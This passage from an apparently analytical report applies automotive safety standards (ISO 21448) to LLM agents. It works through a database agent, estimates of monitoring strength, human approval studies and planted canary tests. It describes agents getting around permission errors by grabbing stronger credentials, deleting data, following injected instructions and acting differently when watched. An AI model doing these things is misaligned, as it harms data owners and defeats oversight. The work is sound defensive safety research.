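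"Works in staging" described where the agent started, but its token gave it access to much more. The test in the table's account row would rule out such a token, and the test in the reversibility row would fail if the agent could reach the backups. Both tests would have to cover commands to the hosting provider, because tests built only into the database tools would have missed the command that did the damage.

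### Listing effects when nobody can list situations

A sceptic can accept the table and still doubt that it describes a domain in the carmakers' sense. Rain and lane width are measurable, whereas an agent meets sentences and programs that nobody has seen before. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the possible failures of such agents are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance. They also note that researchers lack a good way to measure how close two meanings are. Engineers can learn something about a 2.9-metre lane from a test on a 2.8-metre one, but "delete the test records" and "delete the test results" may have very different consequences even though they differ by only one word.

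Published safety tests give the sceptic some support. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 sets of tests for agents. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, but five of the 25 sets for specialised agents did. Perhaps such rules are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything, or few researchers have tried.

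A company can limit an agent's effects without listing the situations that lead to them. A cap of 1,000 deleted rows a day applies regardless of what the agent has read or how it reasons. Shakeri's three statements have the same advantage, since they cover infinitely many situations by constraining a few attributes that matter.

Hong and colleagues tested how far ordinary code can enforce such limits. They examined the rules for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 in-scope rules (74%). Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of those 93. When the rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the code removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed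 at least as many tasks as before.

The 74% figure is less general than it looks. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57 rules, and language models had written those rules because the original tests had none. Counting rules also gives a rule about politeness the same weight as one about a patient's treatment. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, some step-by-step procedures and common sense.

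A company can sometimes rewrite a vague rule so that code can enforce it. For example, a rule might ban an agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing that rule with a block that lifts only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Similarly, the database agent's original job was to delete records the company no longer needs. Software cannot test whether a record is still needed, so the agent's table uses seven years without an order as the criterion instead. The new rule is precise but slightly wrong, because somebody may still need an eight-year-old warranty record.

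Limits on effects cap the damage but don't eliminate it. The agent could still delete 1,000 wrong rows in a day, and a monitor is useful for catching those deletions. The agent could also wrongly tell the administrator that a table is unused, and she might delete it herself. The limits wouldn't catch that, because she would be using her own login.

### Actions that are harmless singly and harmful together

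This reply is tested hardest when harm arises only from a combination of facts. *SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, consists of tasks in which neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but together they are. Each task puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on separate pages. For instance, an agent ordering lunch might see a colleague's allergy on one page and a dish's ingredients on another. Every task has a safe version that differs in one fact about the object, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything. A check that sees only the final order could not distinguish the two versions.

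Some combinations of actions are easy to limit because their harm simply adds up. Each of ten 200-row deletions would pass the per-command limit, but the daily counter stops the agent after five.

Others depend on a gap between two sensible rules. Suppose the agent deletes 150 records on Monday that the company still needs, and all ten conditions hold. That night the company makes a new backup and overwrites the old one. On Tuesday the backup is again less than a day old, so the reversibility test passes, but Monday's records are gone from both the database and the backup. Requiring the company to keep each backup for, say, 30 days would fix this. That requirement is cheap and easy to test, but someone has to foresee the problem to include it.

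Limits on information are even harder to describe. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which judges each tool call separately, acknowledges that it would miss an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database and then combines the results into something restricted. It cites research in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. *AGATE* (2026) adds that a check on a tool call may not detect what other programs or remote services do afterwards. The database agent has a milder version of the problem, since it may read addresses in one table and purchases in another, and a report that joins them could reveal what a particular household bought.

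Software can track where information came from and block a report that joins the two tables. Hong and colleagues found that only five of the 93 enforceable rules needed this kind of tracking or a check on the sequence of calls. The share is probably higher in real deployments, because for two of the three agents they treated each sentence of a written policy as a possible rule, and people who write policies a sentence at a time tend to think about one action at a time. A company can also cut off the agent's access to one of the tables. An agent that cannot read the order table cannot reveal anyone's purchases, although it will also be less useful.

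So the company can limit effects where harm accumulates or where somebody has identified the dangerous combination. Otherwise, it has to rely on monitoring, which may have the same weakness. An approval prompt shows a person one action, so an administrator who reads every prompt carefully can still miss a harmful sequence. If the company measured her m on single destructive commands, the result would overstate how many harmful combinations she stops. To justify a domain that allows such combinations, the company would have to show her the whole session and measure m on sequences.

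## Finding the conditions in which a working agent causes harm

An agent can stay within its domain and still cause harm if the people who wrote the domain overlooked something. For example, the database agent's backup condition can be met every morning while the company permanently loses records it needs. ISO 21448 gives carmakers a procedure for finding such gaps before anyone gets hurt. Much of it applies to agents, including a calculation that links the acceptable error rate to people's ability to intervene.

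### The steps of ISO 21448

ISO (2022) sets out an iterative procedure. Engineers specify what a system should do, identify its hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then search for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict its use and repeat the process. Once they think the design is good enough, they test it.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows an automatic emergency brake through these steps. One hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it. Engineers may set a hazard aside if people can generally control it or if it does no harm, but neither applies here, so they need an acceptance criterion. In ISO's example, needless braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that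 human drivers cause. Engineers can take the rate of those collisions from traffic statistics.

Engineers then look for functional insufficiencies, such as a short-range sensor or a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, and for the conditions that trigger them. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a radar with too narrow a field of view. It causes no trouble on a straight road, but on a curve it detects a slower car too late for the system to brake and avoid a collision.

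ISO's remedies include improving the system, restricting its functions, handing control to the driver and making misuse less likely. After testing, engineers decide whether to recommend release. They also need a plan for monitoring the system in use, because new hazards may appear or the original assumptions may stop being true.

Anyone who applies this to a database has to broaden the definition of harm to include destroyed records, lost money and leaked data. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 21448 takes its definition from an older standard, which limits harm to physical injury or damage to health. Under that definition, an agent could delete every table without causing harm. Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions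 depend on the term. They suggest "behaviour that can lead to a hazard", which also works for agents.

### Where monitoring enters the calculation

Not every error does harm, so ISO lets engineers work back from an acceptable rate of harm to an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. In simplified notation, the formula that Betschinske and colleagues give is:

R = A / (E × U × S)

R is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and A is the acceptable rate of harm. E is the probability that the behaviour happens where it could do harm, U is the probability that nobody then brings it under control, and S is the probability that the result is severe enough to count. If only the agent's monitors could bring the behaviour under control, U is 1 − m.

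Suppose the company accepts one serious loss per 100,000 commands, or about one every four years. Suppose also that every destructive command would cause such a loss unless the administrator stopped it, so E and S are both 1. The company can then accept an agent that issues at most one destructive command in 5,000 if m is 0.95, or one in 50,000 if m is 0.5.

Carmakers therefore already have the arithmetic to formally tie a car's permissions to how well its driver monitors it. But they use it at the design stage, with an estimate of how people will respond, and don't use it to narrow a car's permissions when a particular driver gets tired. Betschinske and colleagues also caution that the probabilities can depend on the system. People may watch a more reliable agent less closely, so a company should not reuse one agent's value of m for another.

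The early step that sets aside controllable hazards is risky for a similar reason. If the company assumes that the administrator will catch bad deletions, it will drop them from the analysis, and nobody will look for the conditions in which she would miss one.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the database agent, they might include these:

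| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The agent deletes expired login sessions | The agent deletes orders after the nightly backup has failed |
| **Unknown until someone finds it** | A customer's name contains a rare character, and the agent copes | A monthly billing job reads a table that the agent treats as unused |

Testing shrinks the hazardous areas in two stages. A tester who runs the agent at the end of the month may discover the billing job, which makes that hazard known. Engineers can then make the agent check which other programs read a table before it deletes anything, so the scenario becomes harmless. Testing can't find every unknown hazard, so ISO also requires evidence that the remaining ones are rare enough.

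The number of scenarios is a poor guide to progress. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, stress that the size of each area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. A team could remove fifty rare hazards and leave one that occurs every month. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but offers no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. For agents, *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audits existing tests of tool calls and reports an "uncovered rate". Such a rate can reveal gaps in the tests, but only among the cases the auditors listed.

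### People who misuse the system or stop watching it

ISO defines misuse as any use the manufacturer did not intend, except tampering and attempts to cause harm. Engineers have to plan for any misuse they could reasonably foresee. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver uses a highway driving system in a city and the car drives through a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its results more severe. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system is steering.

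Misuse can be direct, as when an employee uses the database agent on the payroll system, which it wasn't designed to handle, or indirect, as when an administrator approves commands without reading them.

ISO describes how harm occurs when one condition makes a driving system steer wrongly, the driver isn't watching, and another condition prevents the attention-monitoring camera from detecting this. The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio followed much the same pattern. With an agent, the equivalent would be a harmful command, an administrator who approves it without reading, and an approval screen that can't detect the inattention. On this view, the screen has a functional insufficiency, and the company can't blame the whole failure on a careless employee.

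Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, recommend starting from the intended use and users, then asking how people might depart from that use. Engineers rank the possibilities by likelihood and severity and write scenarios for the worst. Patel and Jung take from ISO a list of causes of indirect misuse that includes fatigue, distraction, monotony and over-reliance on the automation. All four are plausible in someone who reads database commands all day.

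In the simulator scenario, the lane markings disappear during a lane change and the car asks the driver to take over. A response slower than 1.77 seconds counts as misuse. When an AI agent asks for approval, a very fast response is more suspicious than a slow one, because nobody can read a forty-line command in one second.

### The database agent, worked through

The table below applies the method to the database agent as it was before the company wrote the agent's domain, when it could run free-form commands and the administrator was supposed to read each one. The cases are invented, but the failed step resembles the PocketOS deletion.

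| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Harm | Would the administrator notice in time? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous instruction:** a manager asks the agent to "clear out the old trial customers" | Nobody has defined "old" or "trial", and the agent guesses instead of asking | It deletes paying customers who began with a free trial | Probably not, because the command matches the request | Define the group by a field and a date, and show sample records before deletion |
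| **Mislabelled production system:** after a migration, a live server is still called "staging-2" | The agent infers from a server's name whether its data matters | It tries out a destructive change on live data | Very unlikely, because her prompt shows the same wrong name | Check the server's identity, and give the agent separate logins for test and live systems |
| **Failed step:** a permission error stops a clean-up halfway | The agent treats the error as an obstacle to get around | It finds a stronger login in a settings file and deletes a protected table | Perhaps, but the change of login comes after a dozen routine retries | Keep stronger logins out of its reach, and stop the task after a permission error |
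| **Long session:** after six hours, the harness shortens the conversation and drops an early instruction to leave the 2019 orders alone | The limit exists only in the text that the model receives | It deletes orders that the company needs for a tax audit | Only if she remembers the instruction, which a colleague on the next shift may never have seen | Put the limit in the harness, and start a new session for each job |
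| **Unread prompts:** the administrator has approved 400 harmless commands in a row | The approval screen accepts an answer from someone who hasn't read the command | Any of the errors above can go through | No | Send her fewer prompts, and check whether she is reading them |

The mislabelled server shows why attention alone is not enough. *CIVeX* (2026) uses test cases in which the same action, such as a database migration, helps in one context and does harm in another, so a check based only on the action's name does badly. An administrator who sees only the command has the same difficulty. The server's wrong name misleads both her and the agent, so she is likely to approve the very commands the agent gets wrong.

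Monitoring strength therefore depends on the conditions that trigger harm as well as on the person monitoring. Suppose the administrator stops 99% of harmful commands that look wrong, but only 10% of those that look right. If one harmful command in 20 looks right, m is about 0.95. If a migration leaves several servers with misleading names and the share rises to one in three, m falls to about 0.69, although she is watching as carefully as before. If the agent's permitted actions were formally tied to the earlier measurement, it would be allowed to do too much.

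Most of the remedies in the table work however closely humans monitor the agent, so the main reasons to match permissions to monitoring are hazards the company has not found and tasks where a fixed limit would also block useful work.

### Attempts to apply the method to agents

Nobody appears to have published a full ISO 21448 analysis of a tool-using language-model agent. By comparison, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers on automated driving alone.

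Some researchers use language models to help analyse other systems. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), agents retrieve passages from ISO 21448 (SOTIF) to derive safety requirements. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one model to invent rare situations for an autonomous system and a second to criticise them, then run the scenarios in simulation. A company could use the same approach to search for an agent's unknown hazards. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) instead treat agents as the systems that need to be safe, and draw on SOTIF to describe safety and robustness. However, they use it to compare designs, not as a procedure to carry out on a particular design.

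*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) comes close to a search for triggering conditions by tracing 170 unsafe test episodes, from 12 models, back to the context that triggered each one and the agent's first unsafe decision. The most common cause was weak reasoning about the agent's authority (48 episodes), followed by giving in to an attacker (40), misreading the context (29) and failing to think through consequences (26). In 79 episodes, the agent broke a limit on its authority or a requirement for confirmation. The scenarios were machine-generated, so these proportions don't show how often each problem occurs in real work, but they suggest that a company should first look for situations in which an agent could misjudge its own permissions.

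### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the agent does no harm. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For n above about 30, that bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim with 95% confidence that at most one action in 1,000 is harmful, a company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without harm. ISO's rule for road tests has the same form, but uses distance driven instead of the number of trials.

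At 500 commands a week, the database agent would take six weeks to complete 3,000 trials. Supporting a claim of one in 5,000 would take 30 weeks, and supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take more than eleven years. Testers can go faster by running many copies of the agent at once on copies of the database, which carmakers cannot do on real roads.

The test can also fail an agent that meets the claim. An agent that causes harm once in 5,000 actions on average is five times better than the claimed rate of one in 1,000, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Betschinske and colleagues explain that after a failure, testers cannot keep adding trials until the average looks better, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass. Testers have to start a new test, after modifying the system if the failure was serious enough. If they decide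 in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 4,740 trials.

A known triggering condition requires less testing. ISO allows engineers to estimate separately how often the condition occurs and how often the system then misbehaves, and to multiply the two. Suppose logs show, with 95% confidence, that at most one command in 50 follows a permission error. If engineers then deliberately cause permission errors in 60 trials and the agent does no harm, they can conclude, also with 95% confidence, that it does harm after at most 5% of such errors. Together, these results would imply, with at least 90% confidence, that permission errors lead to harm in at most one command in 1,000, but they would provide no evidence about other hazards.

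The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Three thousand versions of one request are closer to a single trial, and so is one session of 3,000 commands in which an early mistake affects everything after it. Tests made up of deliberately risky cases overstate the error rate for ordinary work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test of this kind, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time.

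Testers must also be able to recognise harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical treatments, warns that a finding of no side effects depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. A tester who checks only for missing database tables will record no harm when the agent has changed the wrong rows. Trials must also run long enough to settle the outcome. *agent-risk* (2026) shows that if too many stop early, no number of trials can reliably certify an agent.

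If the company collects its trials from supervised work, it should count the harmful commands the agent proposes, including those the administrator stops. Otherwise her interventions will lower the agent's measured rate of harm, and multiplying by 1 − m will count them a second time.

Some harms are too rare for any of this testing to find. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a rate too low for tests of realistic size to reveal unsafe outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For such harms, the company has to rely on removing the agent's ability to cause them.

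### Where the method strains

ISO's procedure starts from a specified function, but nobody can fully specify what a language-model agent will do. *ARGOS* (2026) makes this objection about robots, arguing that existing methods of hazard analysis start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and fail when the behaviour comes from users' open-ended instructions. Restricting the agent to a narrow domain partly solves this, because analysts can start from the damage each permitted tool could do and work back to the conditions that might lead to it.

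The 3,000 trials tested one model with one set of instructions and tools, so their results may not hold after a model update. A new model may fail in different conditions even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Carmakers have a similar problem with new versions of their systems, and Betschinske and colleagues report that engineers have no established method for adjusting figures from earlier versions. Agents are easier to retest, because the company can run the same test tasks on the new model. But if developers have tuned the agent on those tasks in the meantime, its results will overstate how well it does on new tasks.

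The arithmetic also assumes that triggering conditions turn up by chance, but an attacker chooses them. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, but a company cannot separate safety from security so easily when its agents constantly read text from strangers. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) reviews research in which hidden instructions in a tool's output redirected an agent, or made it pick the wrong tool or misuse the right one. Suppose one planted message in 1,000 would make the database agent leak customer records. That rate might be tolerable if messages were random, but an attacker can try thousands of wordings and reuse the one that works. A clean record on ordinary messages is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist attacks, and the company needs limits that hold even when the agent obeys the attacker.

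Finally, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Unlike a car's radar, a language model may infer from an artificial customer list that nothing is at stake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that adding other kinds of evidence may not help much. If the model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits how much evaluators can learn from them combined.

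Trials on real work are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. But if an administrator reads every command during those trials, the agent may be able to tell that it is being watched, and it might behave differently once she stops. The company could check by letting the agent work unwatched on data the company can restore, then examining every command.

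## Measuring how strong the monitoring is

The calculations so far have mostly used an m of 0.95 for an administrator who reads every command. That number was a convenient guess, and studies of people who approve agents' actions suggest it is far too high. A company that wants to base an agent's permissions on m has to measure m, starting by identifying the ways monitoring can fail.

### Four steps that must all succeed

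Monitoring prevents harm only if the harmful action reaches the monitor, the monitor recognises it as harmful, recognition comes early enough, and the attempt to stop it works. Monitoring strength is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

m = P(reaches) × P(recognised) × P(in time) × P(stop works)

Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an m of only 0.66. If any of the probabilities is zero, m is zero.

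Suppose the administrator clicks "don't ask again" for the deletion tool. The agent no longer asks her about deletions, so her m for them is zero even if she would have recognised every bad one. Many developers have done something similar. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had nearly equivalent rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all prompts.

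A monitor may also see an action without being able to tell that it is harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that cleans up a software project before rebuilding it. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's build file defines the command that way. Someone who sees only the command, and approves it because it is normally safe, will miss every harmful case. When the researchers hid destructive code inside tools that harmless-looking commands would run, between 35% and 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under six existing approval systems. The rate fell to 7.8% when software first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed an automated approver what the command had done.

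Timing matters most when an action can't be reversed. If a bookkeeper reviews an agent's payments each morning, but the money went out the night before and can't be recovered, m is zero even if the bookkeeper spots every fraudulent invoice.

Finally, the stop itself may not work. The administrator might see a disastrous deletion begin and immediately close the agent's session, but the database server might still finish the job because it has already accepted it. A refusal can also fail if the agent then gets the same result by a route that nobody reviews.

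*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 software-operations tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the automated check, because auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project folder without review. The check missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed, and 81.0% of all out-of-scope actions went through, so m was 0.19 on these tasks. Since the check caught 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed, about 64% of all out-of-scope actions must have reached it (0.19 / 0.297). Even a perfect check could not have raised m above about 0.64 without reviewing more actions.

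### Anthropic's approval study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared people with its automated check on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

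The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check caught 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
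| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have caught 90.5%, which is 1 minus the product of their miss rates. The difference is small because the check allowed only 116 commands. The testers refused 6 of those, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Their m was about 15% on the commands the check blocked and 5% on those it missed, presumably because some commands were hard for both. A company that assumed independence would overestimate what a person adds to the check by a factor of more than two.

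People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's performance stayed about the same. The database administrator reads about 100 commands a day, so she would pass that point every afternoon. With an m of 0.136, her agent would destroy needed data 4.5 times a year, only slightly less than 5.2. With the check's m of 0.89, it would do so about once every 21 months.

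### How far the result carries

Unlike the administrator, who knows her database and would have to explain its loss, the testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project, and they may not have known which files mattered. But they had advantages that she lacks, because they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. The study also tested people who approve prompts while doing something else, so we can infer little from it about a trained reviewer whose only job is to read commands.

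Anthropic, which sells the product with the automated check, does not say how many different commands it used. If the testers saw variations on a few dozen commands, the 1,053 sessions would give a much less precise estimate of the check's m than 1,053 independent sessions would. Anthropic also does not say how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the same sessions.

Still, other studies have found weak recognition. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, though a biased recommendation is harder to spot than a destructive command. In *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 Python programmers used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that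 passed the tests provided. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. When they failed to fix a fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a company can't measure m by asking people how well they are monitoring.

A measurement of monitoring strength can't rely on the reviewers' reputation for being careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review and action review need to be measured separately, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

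The strength of monitoring depends on what the approval screen shows as well as on the person. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Some requests were harmful only because of earlier steps, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from forbidden data. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the user's original restriction, the history of the file and a sentence on the combined effect approved 24.2%. The fuller screen raised recognition, the share of unsafe requests denied, from 0.45 to 0.76, but the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers approved slightly fewer harmless requests (86% instead of 92%). Most of the gain probably came from the extra information rather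 than how it was presented, because a chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the fuller screen could be chance.

Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, so a company should not expect 0.76 from someone who sees one destructive command in 5,000. The comparison between screens is more likely to carry over to that setting than the numbers are.

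### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

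These percentages depend on how often the agent attempted something harmful as well as how often the check missed it, so they are not miss rates. A bigger problem is that they cover only sessions the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic does not say what share was flagged in each mode. Suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so auto mode would have the slightly worse record. Developers also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval because their work is riskier. The comparison suggests that manual approval often fails in practice, but it does not show how much of the difference between modes is due to the check.

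In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but an approval rate alone is poor evidence of it. If one command in 5,000 is destructive, a perfect reviewer approves 99.98% of commands. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. A company could test whether its staff read plans more carefully than single prompts by planting the same harmful step in some of each and comparing how often people catch it.

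### Planting harmless tests

An organisation can measure its own m much as Anthropic's vendor did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether its overseer notices. Many airports already test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require such systems, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

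For the database agent, the company would write harmful commands like those identified in its hazard analysis, such as a deletion on a mislabelled server or an update to the wrong rows. The harness would insert one among the agent's real commands at random times. It would never run the planted command, even if the administrator approved it, and would tell her it was a test as soon as she answered. Otherwise, she might waste time investigating an attack that never happened, or later dismiss a real one as a test.

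The harness should insert the test command before it applies the permission rules. If an old "don't ask again" setting lets the command through without a prompt, the company should count that as a miss, because a real command would have gone through too. The last two factors need a different kind of test. Someone can start a harmless long job on the test copy, press stop, and see whether the job halts. Where people review actions afterwards, the company can compare their response time with the time available before the damage becomes permanent.

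Tests may briefly improve the monitoring they measure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The share of hidden faults they caught also rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the rise. The samples are small, but a company should leave long, irregular gaps between tests and be wary of results from a test that soon follows another.

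How often the company tests also affects the result. One planted command in every 100 would give five tests a week, but it would make destructive commands about fifty times as common as they really are, and people find common targets more easily. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security officers have the same problem, and that training doesn't remove it. The measured m therefore applies to an administrator who regularly sees planted commands. If the company stops the tests but keeps using that m, it will probably overestimate how well she monitors the agent.

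The evidence on whether permanent testing keeps people alert is not encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to help people find rare targets using seven methods. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also led people to report more targets that weren't there. The breast-screening study found that inserting known targets did no better than having two people examine each case.

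### How many tests are enough

Suppose the administrator is tested five times a week and catches 95% of the planted commands. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for m after different numbers of tests, and what the interval implies for a database that would otherwise have 5.2 losses a year.

| Tests | Caught | Time needed | Interval for m | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 4 weeks | 0.75 to 0.999 | less than 0.01 to 1.3 |
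| 100 | 95 | 20 weeks | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| 400 | 380 | 80 weeks | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.16 to 0.40 |

Twenty tests are nearly useless for confirming good monitoring, because the losses depend on 1 − m, which could be anywhere from almost zero to a quarter. A hundred tests give a usable estimate. A company that only needs to show that m is above some minimum can run fewer tests if the administrator makes no mistakes. If she catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that m is at least 0.90. Catching 59 out of 59 would raise that minimum to 0.95.

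Bad monitoring takes far fewer tests to detect. If she catches 2 of the first 20, the upper end of the interval is 0.32, so the company learns within a month that it cannot rely on her prompts.

Testing takes much longer if m varies. Estimating m separately for five types of command, in the morning and in the afternoon, would require ten samples of 100 tests, which would take almost four years. Pooling tests from several administrators is faster but gives the team's average m, which may differ from the m of the one person who receives the agent's next command. The company will probably have to test the most dangerous types of command properly and assume m is low for the rest. It should also repeat the tests, because people may lose skill after months of supervising an agent.

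### How people learn to pass

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to improve their scores on it. They also point out that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance.

The simplest way for an administrator to get a perfect m is to refuse every command, but then the agent does no work, so the company must also record how many harmless commands she refuses. She might also learn to recognize the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the artificial images airports use sometimes contain visual flaws or show unrealistic situations. A planted command could be recognizable in the same way, for instance if it names a table that doesn't exist. Administrators will share such clues with each other, and the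 measured m will rise while the real one stays the same.

Indirect measures are even easier to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays constant. Review time is informative. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But once staff know that a quick answer looks bad, they can open a prompt and wait before answering, much as a brief glance reset Ford's driver monitor.

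Formally tying permissions to m would add to this pressure. If the agent may do more when the administrator scores well, everyone who wants more work from the agent has a reason to help her pass, even if her pay doesn't depend on the score. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. By the same logic, the team that depends on the agent should not design the tests. The testers can adapt commands the agent proposed and someone blocked, which look more natural than invented ones, and use each only a few times.

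### Whether an automated check counts as human monitoring

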